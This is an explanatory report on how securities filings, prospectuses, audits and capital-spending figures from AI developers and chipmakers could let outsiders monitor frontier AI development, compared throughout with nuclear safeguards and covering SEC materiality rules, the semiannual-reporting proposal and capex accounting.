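# Company disclosures, securities filings and capital spending as evidence about AI development

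## Who builds frontier AI, what they publish, and how nuclear monitoring differs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, able to hold a conversation, write software and solve mathematical problems. A few companies train nearly all of them. These companies have to raise very large sums from investors and win paying customers, and in doing so they produce accounts, contracts, technical reports and statements to shareholders. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists can read much of this material without any right to enter a building or question an employee. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, outsiders could use the same documents to judge whether the limits hold. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, which is discouraging because states run those programs and keep them secret.

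### The companies and their chips

The best-known frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. Meta also trains large models, as does the rocket company SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. China's leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

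An AI company can be called "private" either because no state owns it or because it sells no shares on a stock exchange. "Unlisted" is clearer for the second sense, and the distinction matters because listed companies have to publish far more than unlisted ones.

Until mid-2026, AI-only developers were mostly unlisted, at least in the United States. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering on November 18, at $83 each for 980 million shares, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for many years. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026.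 DeepSeek and Moonshot were unlisted at the start of the year.

OpenAI is the large exception. It filed draft papers confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026). Friar had said in an interview carried by Fortune (2026) that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet." The chief executive, Sam Altman, has been less definite, telling employees to expect a listing within a year but adding that progress on self-improving AI might delay it, since "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. Outsiders may therefore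 wait longer to see OpenAI's accounts, perhaps the ones they would most like to read, if its technology starts to advance very quickly.

Developers need compute, the computing power of specialized AI chips, for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting a new model's internal numbers until it predicts and acts well. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer users' questions and carry out their tasks. Many chips can do either job, so a chip count alone does not show which one they are doing.

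Most of the chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. All five are listed in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding up a mixed stock of chips takes a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after a widely used chip from Nvidia. Epoch takes the highest speed at which each type of chip can do 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, and divides it by the speed of an H100:

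H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak speed of that type ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Nvidia's later B200 chip can do about 4.5 quadrillion such operations a second, compared with about 2 quadrillion for the H100, so 100,000 B200s equal about 225,000 H100e. This figure reflects maximum arithmetic speed and excludes memory and the connections between chips, which determine how much of that speed a real job can use. Epoch AI warns that the unit does not perfectly reflect real performance, and Epoch's data on chip ownership also miss some of the world's chips.

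Hyperscalers often rent their chips to other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, so a data center owner's accounts can show the facility without showing whose model runs there. Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to most of the industry, are one step further removed from the models. Google and Amazon design their own chips, Google with help from Broadcom, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these firms' chips. All of these chip designers and manufacturers are publicly listed. The main exception in the industry is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which is owned by its employees and not listed on any exchange, although it publishes an annual report.

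### The records

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of document. One is the periodic report, the account of its business that a listed US company files every quarter (Form 10-Q) and every year (Form 10-K). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to September is a typical example. It contains unaudited financial statements, notes that explain them, management's discussion of the results, and sections on legal proceedings and internal controls. The balance sheet shows cash of $51.3 billion, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. The list of plans that might not succeed includes the expansion of "nameplate compute" and the supply of power and GPUs (the type of chip on which most AI runs), but also Starship launches and mobile phone service. A reader who wants to follow only the AI therefore has to separate it from the rocket and satellite business.

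A company files a prospectus (Form S-1) before it first sells shares to the public, and the filing can reveal a great deal about a firm that has never published accounts. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, counted 335 pages, 94 of them about risks. The prospectus showed that Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It also named the company's compute suppliers for the first time and listed the dollars owed to each. The first version left the third quarter's revenue blank. Companies fill such gaps in amendments, so the date of a version matters to anyone who cites it.

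On an earnings call, executives of a listed company present the quarter's results and take questions from financial analysts. They sometimes give details, such as a shortage of power or chips, that the written report leaves vague.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about its own model, usually at release. It describes the model's tested abilities, its risks and the safeguards around it. System cards are unrelated to securities law, and unlisted developers publish them too.

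Press reports supply some of the information missing from the other records. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but The Next Web, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had told investors it had $6.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Readers of such a story cannot see the document behind it. They also need to check which measure a figure uses. Friar's slides for staff showed a "run rate," which projects recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI's had recently passed $40 billion, which looks much larger than $6.7 billion a quarter, but both figures can be correct for a growing company.

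### How nuclear monitoring works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Monitoring starts with each state declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit to count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. They leave behind seals and cameras that would show whether anyone had moved anything between visits.

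The central calculation is a piece of bookkeeping. For each facility and period,

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

where the closing stock is what people find when they physically measure the material. The answer is rarely exactly zero, since scales have errors and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA sets its goals by the amount from which somebody might make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

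IAEA inspections work well for material that a state has declared, but they can miss secret work. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret, with some of the work at the same site they had been visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give the agency more information and wider access, including to places where they have declared no material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes do not have to open their weapons programs to the agency.

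Outside analysts can also monitor nuclear weapons programs without a right of access or the state's consent. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. Others search customs and shipping records for goods that a weapons program has to buy, such as vacuum pumps and special steels.

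People often use "verification" for everything in the last four paragraphs, which describe at least three activities. The Middlebury researchers were monitoring, which means gathering evidence over time about what somebody is doing. They had no Chinese declaration to test. If customs records had separately shown unusual shipments of construction steel to Yumen, that would have been corroboration, which is agreement between two sources that could have disagreed. Verification in the strict sense means checking a specific claim or promise against evidence that its maker does not control. An inspector does this by weighing plutonium on scales the state does not control and comparing the result with the state's books.

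Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the word more loosely, to mean any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to the rules. That definition is broad enough that it might include a good newspaper. The narrower sense seems more useful for company records, because companies write most of these themselves and readers always have to ask how much they can check independently.

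For example, in August 2026 The Next Web, again relaying The Wall Street Journal, put Anthropic's second-quarter sales at about $11.6 billion. In October the prospectus gave $11.6 billion for the same quarter, as Parekh noted. The match is good evidence that the reporters had Anthropic's figure right, but weak evidence about the revenue itself, because both figures came from Anthropic. A matching figure from the customers who paid the bills would be stronger evidence.

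The lesson of Iraq also applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: showing that the declared uses of large amounts of compute follow the rules, and showing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Its scheme relies mainly on devices in or beside the chips and on people with inside knowledge. It treats satellite images and open-source information (anything an outsider can lawfully obtain, including company filings such as annual reports) only as less robust supplements.

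### Is AI easier for outsiders to follow?

The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. Private companies, rather than states, build frontier AI.
2. The law makes those companies publish information about themselves.
3. What they publish bears on the things that an agreement would limit, such as chips, data centers and training runs.
4. Outsiders can rely on what the companies publish, or can check it.

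The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a state laboratory builds frontier AI and files nothing, the argument fails however strict securities law is. Even honest accounts are little use for an agreement about dangerous training runs if they contain only financial figures. The premise about who builds AI comes first because the other three are about companies.

The description fits December 2026 well. Every leading developer is a company, and five listed companies own most of the compute. The money comes largely from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, by Parekh's reading of the prospectus, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone. On the public record, governments are still modest customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth at most $200 million each. Some states run their own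 developers. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models, but these models have not been at the frontier.

It is less clear that this sets AI apart from nuclear weapons, because listed companies that publish accounts build those too. Northrop Grumman is developing the next American land-based missile, Sentinel, and builds the B-21 bomber. General Dynamics builds the submarines that will carry Lockheed Martin's Trident missiles. BAE Systems builds Britain's submarines, and a joint venture of Airbus and Safran makes France's submarine-launched missiles.

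Campaigners have used this since the early 2010s. *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a research project of the Dutch peace organization PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), uses annual reports and government contract notices to identify the companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons and their key parts. It then uses financial records to identify who owns those companies' shares and bonds and who lends to them. Recent editions have named about two dozen producers and well over 200 banks, pension funds and other investors, which the campaigners press to sell their holdings.

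The method shows who builds which nuclear weapon system, under what contracts and with whose money. It sometimes reveals financial problems too. When Northrop Grumman reported a charge of about $1.56 billion on the B-21 in January 2024, outsiders learned that the company expected to lose money on the first aircraft, even though the Air Force had published little about the program's costs. But the accounts don't show how many warheads there are or where they are kept, and Northrop Grumman's reports attribute part of its sales to "restricted" programs without giving details. The method also covers only the private sector. In Russia, China and North Korea, state bodies do most of the work, and the campaigners find much less.

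So a technology can stay hidden even when listed companies work on it. Nuclear weapons are hidden because each program has a single customer, which pays for everything and has the power to classify the product. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell to the public and to other businesses, and have to persuade investors that the product is good. The first premise would be stronger if it said that private companies build frontier AI with investors' money and mainly for private customers, because having private customers explains much of why frontier AI is more visible than nuclear weapons.

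That premise could fail even if no company disappeared. A government might buy a developer's best models for its own use and classify the work, while the developer kept filing quarterly reports that showed growing restricted revenue. It might also take over a project or start one. Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, assume that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future and that well-resourced states are the most likely to cheat. This is a framing choice rather than a forecast, and it makes sense for designing a system that has to withstand the worst case. Governments would probably accept binding limits on AI only if they thought it decisive for their security, and a government that thinks so has strong reason to take control of development. Company records might therefore lose much of their value as evidence at about the time an agreement came into force.

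A state project would still need chips, and few firms can make the best ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers partly because the supply chain is so narrow. A large government order should have some visible effect on Nvidia's or TSMC's accounts, even if they don't name the buyer. This evidence is much less useful for monitoring a state that can rely on its own chipmaker, as China increasingly can with Huawei.

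The shift from private to government customers would also leave traces, at least in the United States. No government could quietly seize a company of Anthropic's size a month after its shares began to trade. If the shift were slower, an accounting rule could reveal it. A listed company has to disclose any customer that supplies a tenth or more of its annual revenue, and the federal government counts as one customer. But a developer could do a great deal of secret government work before reaching that threshold. A tenth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $1.6 billion, roughly eight times the ceiling of its 2025 defense contract.

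## What securities law makes companies disclose

The rule about customers who supply a tenth of revenue is part of the American securities law that Congress began passing in the 1930s, after the stock market crash of 1929, to protect people who buy shares and bonds. This law makes companies publish a great deal, so the second premise holds for any company it covers. But the main test for whether a company must disclose something is whether an investor would want to know it. Researchers use filings for a different purpose, to follow AI, and most of the gaps they find result from that difference.

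### Who has to file

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register shares or bonds with the SEC before offering them to the public, and the prospectus is part of that registration. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company must file periodic reports with the SEC if it lists its shares on an American exchange or has sold securities in a registered offering. It must also file them if it has more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 shareholders or at least 500 who are not "accredited" investors (broadly, institutions and wealthy individuals).

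A large private company can easily stay under those limits. The count is based on the names on the company's register, so an investment fund with hundreds of backers usually counts as one shareholder. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count. Under an exemption called Regulation D, a company may also sell an unlimited amount of stock to accredited investors. It then only has to file Form D, a short notice that gives the size of the offering and the names of the company's officers but includes no financial statements. Companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion this way in 2025. Exemptions like these allow OpenAI to raise large sums without publishing a balance sheet.

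The listed parent company must report, but it may disclose little about the part of the business that builds AI. Google DeepMind files nothing of its own with the SEC. Its parent, Alphabet, reports the cost of developing its general-purpose models under "Alphabet-level activities," along with various corporate costs. Foreign companies with shares in New York, such as Alibaba, file an annual report but are mostly exempt from the quarterly one.

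### What a filing has to contain

The SEC's Regulation S-X governs the financial statements, and Regulation S-K governs most other disclosures. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* lists the business description, risk factors, management's discussion and executive pay among the disclosures S-K covers.

The audited accounts in the annual report include a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Management's discussion must explain why the results changed. It must also cover known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, and the company's material cash needs, including planned capital expenditure. If a shortage of chips or electricity is likely to hold back sales, the company should say so in this discussion.

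The company also has to attach certain contracts, including material agreements outside the ordinary course of business and ordinary ones on which the business substantially depends. The latter could include a developer's largest compute lease. Companies may black out some terms in these contracts. Between periodic reports, a company has four business days to announce certain events on Form 8-K, such as signing a major contract or losing its auditor.

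Risk factor sections are long, filling more than a quarter of Anthropic's prospectus, and are harder to use as evidence. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the SEC's chairman and the head of its corporation finance division both consider these sections excessively long and defensive. A company has good reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because a warning helps if an investor later sues. Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company is worried about it.

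Neither rulebook specifically requires a company to disclose how many chips it runs, how much computing power went into a model, or what that model can do. A company has to disclose these facts only if they fall under one of the general headings, and usually only if they are material.

### What counts as material

The legal meaning of "material" comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, had left out facts about how much influence a buyer already had over TSC. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too loose and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that it must significantly alter the "total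 mix" of available information. The Court feared that a lower bar would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, has used the same image to argue for cutting disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan*.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The company argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court disagreed and said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude:

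weight of an uncertain event ≈ probability that it happens × size of its effect on the company

The Court gave no number above which the result is material. Accountants had meanwhile adopted a threshold for errors in financial statements, commonly 5% of the relevant figure. The SEC staff's 1999 guidance, Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, accepts the 5% threshold as a first step but says that nobody may rely on it alone.

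Suppose that Anthropic spent $100 million of compute on training one model. In a filing of November 2, 2026, the company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, so

$100 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.6%

The run would have to cost $850 million to reach 5% of one quarter's revenue. A $100 million run would be far too small for Anthropic to have to report on size alone, but it could still produce a model that the European Union's AI Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". The Act applies that presumption to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, $100 million pays for 40 million hours on an H100. If the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that comes to roughly 6 × 10^25 operations.

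The $100 million is a larger share of Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, at about 18% of $567 million. If the company had left this cost out of its accounts, the omission would matter a great deal because the reported loss would be wrong. But if it included the cost in its total compute bill, the accounts would be correct, and the 5% threshold would not entitle anyone to see the cost of each run.

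Under *Basic*, a training run could also be material because of what it might earn. A $100 million run with an even chance of producing a model that earns $10 billion a year has an expected annual revenue of $5 billion, which an investor would care about. The company could probably satisfy that investor by describing the product it hopes to sell, without mentioning the run's size. Harm to outsiders, such as from a model that made it easier to build a biological weapon, would be material only through its effect on the company, by way of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

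### When a small sum is material

The 1999 guidance lists reasons why a small misstatement might still be material. It might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, increase managers' pay, affect compliance with regulations or conceal an unlawful transaction. Nvidia recently disclosed a problem whose importance did not depend on its size. AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the chipmaker said it lacked effective internal controls because senior management had failed to set the right "tone at the top." Senior managers had not reported relationships that company policy required them to report.

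For an AI agreement, the most relevant reason for disclosure is a broken law. Suppose a government wrote a limit on training runs into national law, and a developer broke it with a $100 million run. The penalty would matter more than the cost of the run. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or twenty times the cost of the run, and an order to withdraw the model could cost more.

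American courts have generally held that companies need not disclose wrongdoing they haven't been charged with. In a 2014 case about the bank UBS, a federal appeals court wrote that "disclosure is not a rite of confession." The duty to disclose becomes much firmer once a government opens proceedings, but by then that government already knows about the alleged wrongdoing.

A legislature could require companies to disclose a fact whether or not it is material. Many line items in Regulation S-K already have no materiality test, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026). Some of the regulation's fixed thresholds are tiny compared with AI spending. Companies must report many dealings with their own directors and executives above $120,000, and some environmental cases with potential penalties of $300,000. A requirement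 to disclose every training run above a given amount of compute would be an ordinary rule.

The SEC is now moving the other way. In January 2026 it began a review of Regulation S-K to focus it on what a reasonable investor would find important, according to DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. This might make filings easier to read, but it could also remove non-financial details that are useful for following AI even though they have little effect on share prices.

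### False statements, half-truths and silence

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's statements misleading. The rule covers unlisted companies too, so OpenAI may not lie to its investors even though it does not have to publish its accounts.

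*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) settled what happens when a company says nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil and other liquids in large tanks. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that demand for its storage had dropped, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that management's discussion should have covered the cap as a known trend.

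The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on, even when another rule required the company to speak. Investors can still sue over a half-truth, which the Court compared to a child who has eaten a whole cake telling his parents he had dessert, rather than not mentioning the cake at all. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out a required item, but investors lost one of their means of enforcing the duty. The precedent is uncomfortable for AI because Macquarie had left out the effect of an international agreement on its business.

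A developer that has secretly broken a limit on training runs makes a false statement if its annual report says that all its runs were within the limit. If the report says that all runs in its American data centers were within the limit, and the run that broke the limit took place abroad, the developer has probably told a half-truth. If the report never mentions training runs, investors will struggle to sue under Rule 10b-5, so a cautious lawyer would recommend saying nothing. An agreement that relied on company filings would therefore need to make each developer state its compliance in specific terms, so that breaking the agreement also meant lying to investors.

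A warning that something might happen can be a misleading half-truth if it has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its next two quarterly reports said that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that shareholders could sue on this basis, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer would face the same problem if it warned that its model might be stolen after a thief had already copied it.

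Accounts can also mislead while following the accounting rules. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) discusses Global Crossing, a telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC alleged that the company's filings did not make clear that some buyers of its network capacity were also selling capacity to it, or that its results increasingly depended on these reciprocal deals. The company settled a class action for $325 million. Connor and colleagues see a similar danger when a chipmaker invests in an AI developer whose spending on cloud services pays for the chipmaker's own products. Outsiders could mistake such sales for independent demand and misjudge how fast AI is growing.

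Investors filed two suits against Oracle in early 2026. One alleges that Oracle gave too little warning of how much more it planned to borrow, and the other concerns its growing reliance on revenue from OpenAI. Shareholder suits like these can bring facts to light, but plaintiffs under Rule 10b-5 must have bought or sold the securities, which rules out a campaign group that owns no shares. They must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

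### What auditors check

An audit comes closer to verification in the strict sense than anything else in a filing. The auditor is an outside accounting firm that has access to the company's books and can write directly to banks and customers to confirm what the company claims. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's opinion covers the annual financial statements and, at most large companies, the internal controls that produce them. It gives "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material error. Auditors work from samples and set a threshold below which errors concern them less. For a company without steady profits, a common rule of thumb is 0.5% to 1% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so even the low end of that range would exceed $160 million. The $100 million training run could therefore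 fall below its auditor's threshold.

Auditors read management's discussion, the risk factors and the description of the business for material conflicts with the accounts, but they don't test or vouch for these parts. Quarterly accounts get only a "review," in which auditors mostly question management and check whether the figures look plausible. An audit of a cloud computing bill can establish that the company owed the money and recorded it in the right period, but the auditor's job doesn't include finding out what the computing was used for.

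An audit can also turn out to be wrong. Nvidia assessed its controls in January 2026, and its auditor, PwC, examined them. After December's discoveries, Nvidia said that PwC's audit of those controls could no longer be relied on, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). The company had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). The known damage is therefore small, but Nvidia's latest quarterly report is late, and many outsiders use the company's sales figures to estimate the world's stock of AI chips.

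Newly listed companies don't need an assessment of their controls until their second annual report, which for Anthropic would mean early 2028. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a longer period of lighter rules after a first share sale (Manatt, *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance “Make IPOs Great Again” Agenda*), which might delay some of this checking further.

### Prospectuses and forecasts

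A prospectus carries much stricter liability than a periodic report. Under Section 11 of the 1933 act, investors who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over a material falsehood without showing that anybody meant to deceive them. An honest mistake is hardly ever a defense for the company, while directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Section 11 also covers the omission of a material fact that the rules required, so a company can be liable for the kind of silence that did not make Macquarie liable under Rule 10b-5. Damages cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares, a limit of $81.3 billion for Anthropic.

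Securities law treats statements of opinion more leniently than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The Supreme Court held that a sincere belief is not a false statement just because it proves mistaken. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the belief, for example that it never consulted a lawyer. Wording therefore matters when reading an AI company's filings, since "we believe that our training runs comply" is a weaker promise than "our training runs comply."

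Since 1995, a "safe harbor" has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. It applies if the company labels the statements as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. It covers plans and projections, such as a promise to double data center capacity next year, but not claims about current capacity.

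The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it did not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. It also does not limit enforcement by the SEC. Courts have held that specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast, and that defense is still available in an initial public offering. Even so, a developer has more reason to be careful when describing its plans in the prospectus than in any later report. The prospectus may therefore be the best single document that outsiders get, though it goes out of date quickly.

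Some reported figures are partly forecasts. Oracle and other data center owners report "remaining performance obligations," meaning revenue they have yet to earn from signed contracts. Connor and colleagues point out that this number depends on management's judgment about whether customers can and will pay. If the customer is OpenAI, readers can't check that judgment against its accounts.

### The proposal to report twice a year

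American companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed to let them replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S. They would still file an annual report. According to the SEC's fact sheet, *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, Form 10-S would require the same kinds of information as the quarterly form, with an auditor's review but no audit. It would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends. Companies of any size could choose it, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). A company could opt in by ticking a box on its annual report or even its first prospectus, so OpenAI might go public without ever filing a quarterly report.

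Supporters of semiannual reporting cite cost and flexibility. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argues that lighter duties might persuade more companies to go public and stay public. That argument deserves some weight from people who follow AI, because two reports a year from OpenAI would be better than none. President Trump, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *SEC to Revisit Semiannual Reporting After Trump's Call for Change*, had earlier argued that less frequent reports would save money and let managers concentrate on running their companies. Atkins has also given the example of a biotech company that has little to report each quarter while it waits years for approval of its first drug. The example fits AI developers poorly because their revenue, spending and products all change within months.

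Opponents say that investors would learn of trouble later and that insiders would gain an advantage. The Investment Adviser Association told the SEC that long-term investors also need regular figures to monitor debt, cash and emerging risks. It suggested trimming the quarterly report instead (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). By August the SEC had received more than 200,000 comment letters, about 99.5% of them opposed, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Many were form letters, so the count mostly reflects how well the opponents organized. A CFA Institute survey of investment professionals, in which 62% opposed the change, is probably better evidence of what regular readers of company accounts think.

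The two sides also disagree about what companies would do if given the choice, which matters more for monitoring AI. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) predicted that many companies would keep publishing important quarterly figures voluntarily, at least at first. Only 32% of respondents to the CFA Institute survey expected companies to keep filing quarterly reports. Both could be right, because a company might publish its revenue and capital spending in a quarterly press release but stop filing the full report. Outsiders would then lose the report's notes, including updates on purchase commitments, and its updates on legal proceedings and risks.

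The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. In September, the law firm Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) described the rules as widely expected to become final soon. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still called the change a proposal, and reported that a group of professors thought the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms. All three sitting commissioners are Republicans, so Atkins appears to have the votes to adopt the rules, although opponents might then sue.

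A longer gap costs more in AI than in most industries, because a developer's compute can triple or quadruple in a year. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then over *d* days it grows by

*g*^(*d*/365)

A company whose financial year ends in December might file its mid-year report on August 9, 40 days after June ends. Under quarterly reporting, the latest balance sheet available on August 8 is from March 31, about 130 days earlier, and the company's compute has since grown to between 1.5 and 1.6 times what it was. Under half-yearly reporting, the latest balance sheet is from December 31, about 220 days earlier, and compute has grown to between 1.9 and 2.3 times what it was. That balance sheet might therefore cover less than half of the compute the company now runs. A three-month training run could also start and finish between two half-yearly reports and appear only as part of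 one half-year's total costs.

### What other countries require

Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish annual and half-yearly reports and to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. A Hong Kong prospectus normally includes three years of accounts with an accountant's report, so the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of two Chinese frontier developers. MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million and a loss of about $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's prospectus showed that it spent roughly 1.5 billion yuan (a little over $200 million) on computing services for research in 2024, around 70% of its research budget. Britain requires even unlisted companies to file accounts, so DeepMind's British company publishes some figures of its own. It reported revenue of £826 million for 2020, but most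 of that money came from other parts of Alphabet, so the figure mainly shows what Alphabet chose to pay for the research.

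## What capital spending shows about AI chips and data centers

Most training runs are too small to appear separately in company accounts, but spending on the chips and buildings they need is large enough to show up. The five hyperscalers now spend almost $240 billion a quarter on long-lived assets, and each must report its total to the SEC. Researchers therefore rely heavily on this capital expenditure (capex) to estimate how fast AI is growing and who owns the hardware. The totals are good evidence of money spent, but estimating the number of AI chips from them takes several more steps, some of which are little better than informed guesses.

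### What counts as capex

Capex is money a company spends on assets it expects to use for more than a year, such as land, buildings, power equipment and servers. Operating costs are spending on things it uses up sooner, including electricity, salaries and rented computing. If a developer rents chips from Amazon, Amazon records the chips as capex and the developer records the rent as an operating cost, so adding the two would count the same hardware twice.

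Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. A company that pays $6 billion for servers and expects them to last six years reports $6 billion of capex at once, but charges only $1 billion a year against its profits, so a building boom affects profits gradually.

Leases are harder to place. American accounting rules treat a lease as a "finance lease" if it resembles a purchase, for example because it covers most of the building's remaining life. Any other lease is an "operating lease," which resembles ordinary rent. A company that signs a finance lease gains a data center but pays little cash at first, so cash payments alone understate its growth. Epoch AI corrects for this with two figures from SEC filings:

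capex = cash paid for property and equipment + value of assets obtained under new finance leases

Counting new finance leases as well as cash payments can add a lot to a company's measured capital spending. From July to September 2025, Microsoft paid $19.4 billion in cash and took on $11.1 billion of finance leases, for a total of $30.5 billion. Microsoft reported $34.9 billion because it also counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds the repayments on its existing finance leases rather than the value of new ones, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. The capital spending figures that executives give on earnings calls are therefore not quite comparable.

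Operating leases stay outside all of these measures, and a company can change which leases count as operating leases by revising how long it expects its buildings to last. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover a new building's whole expected life and now covers 60% of it, below the 75% that companies commonly use as the test for a finance lease. As a result, Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion with its plans largely unchanged, according to CFO Dive. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog post that tallies the spending, Microsoft cut the figure again in October, to $170 billion, because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

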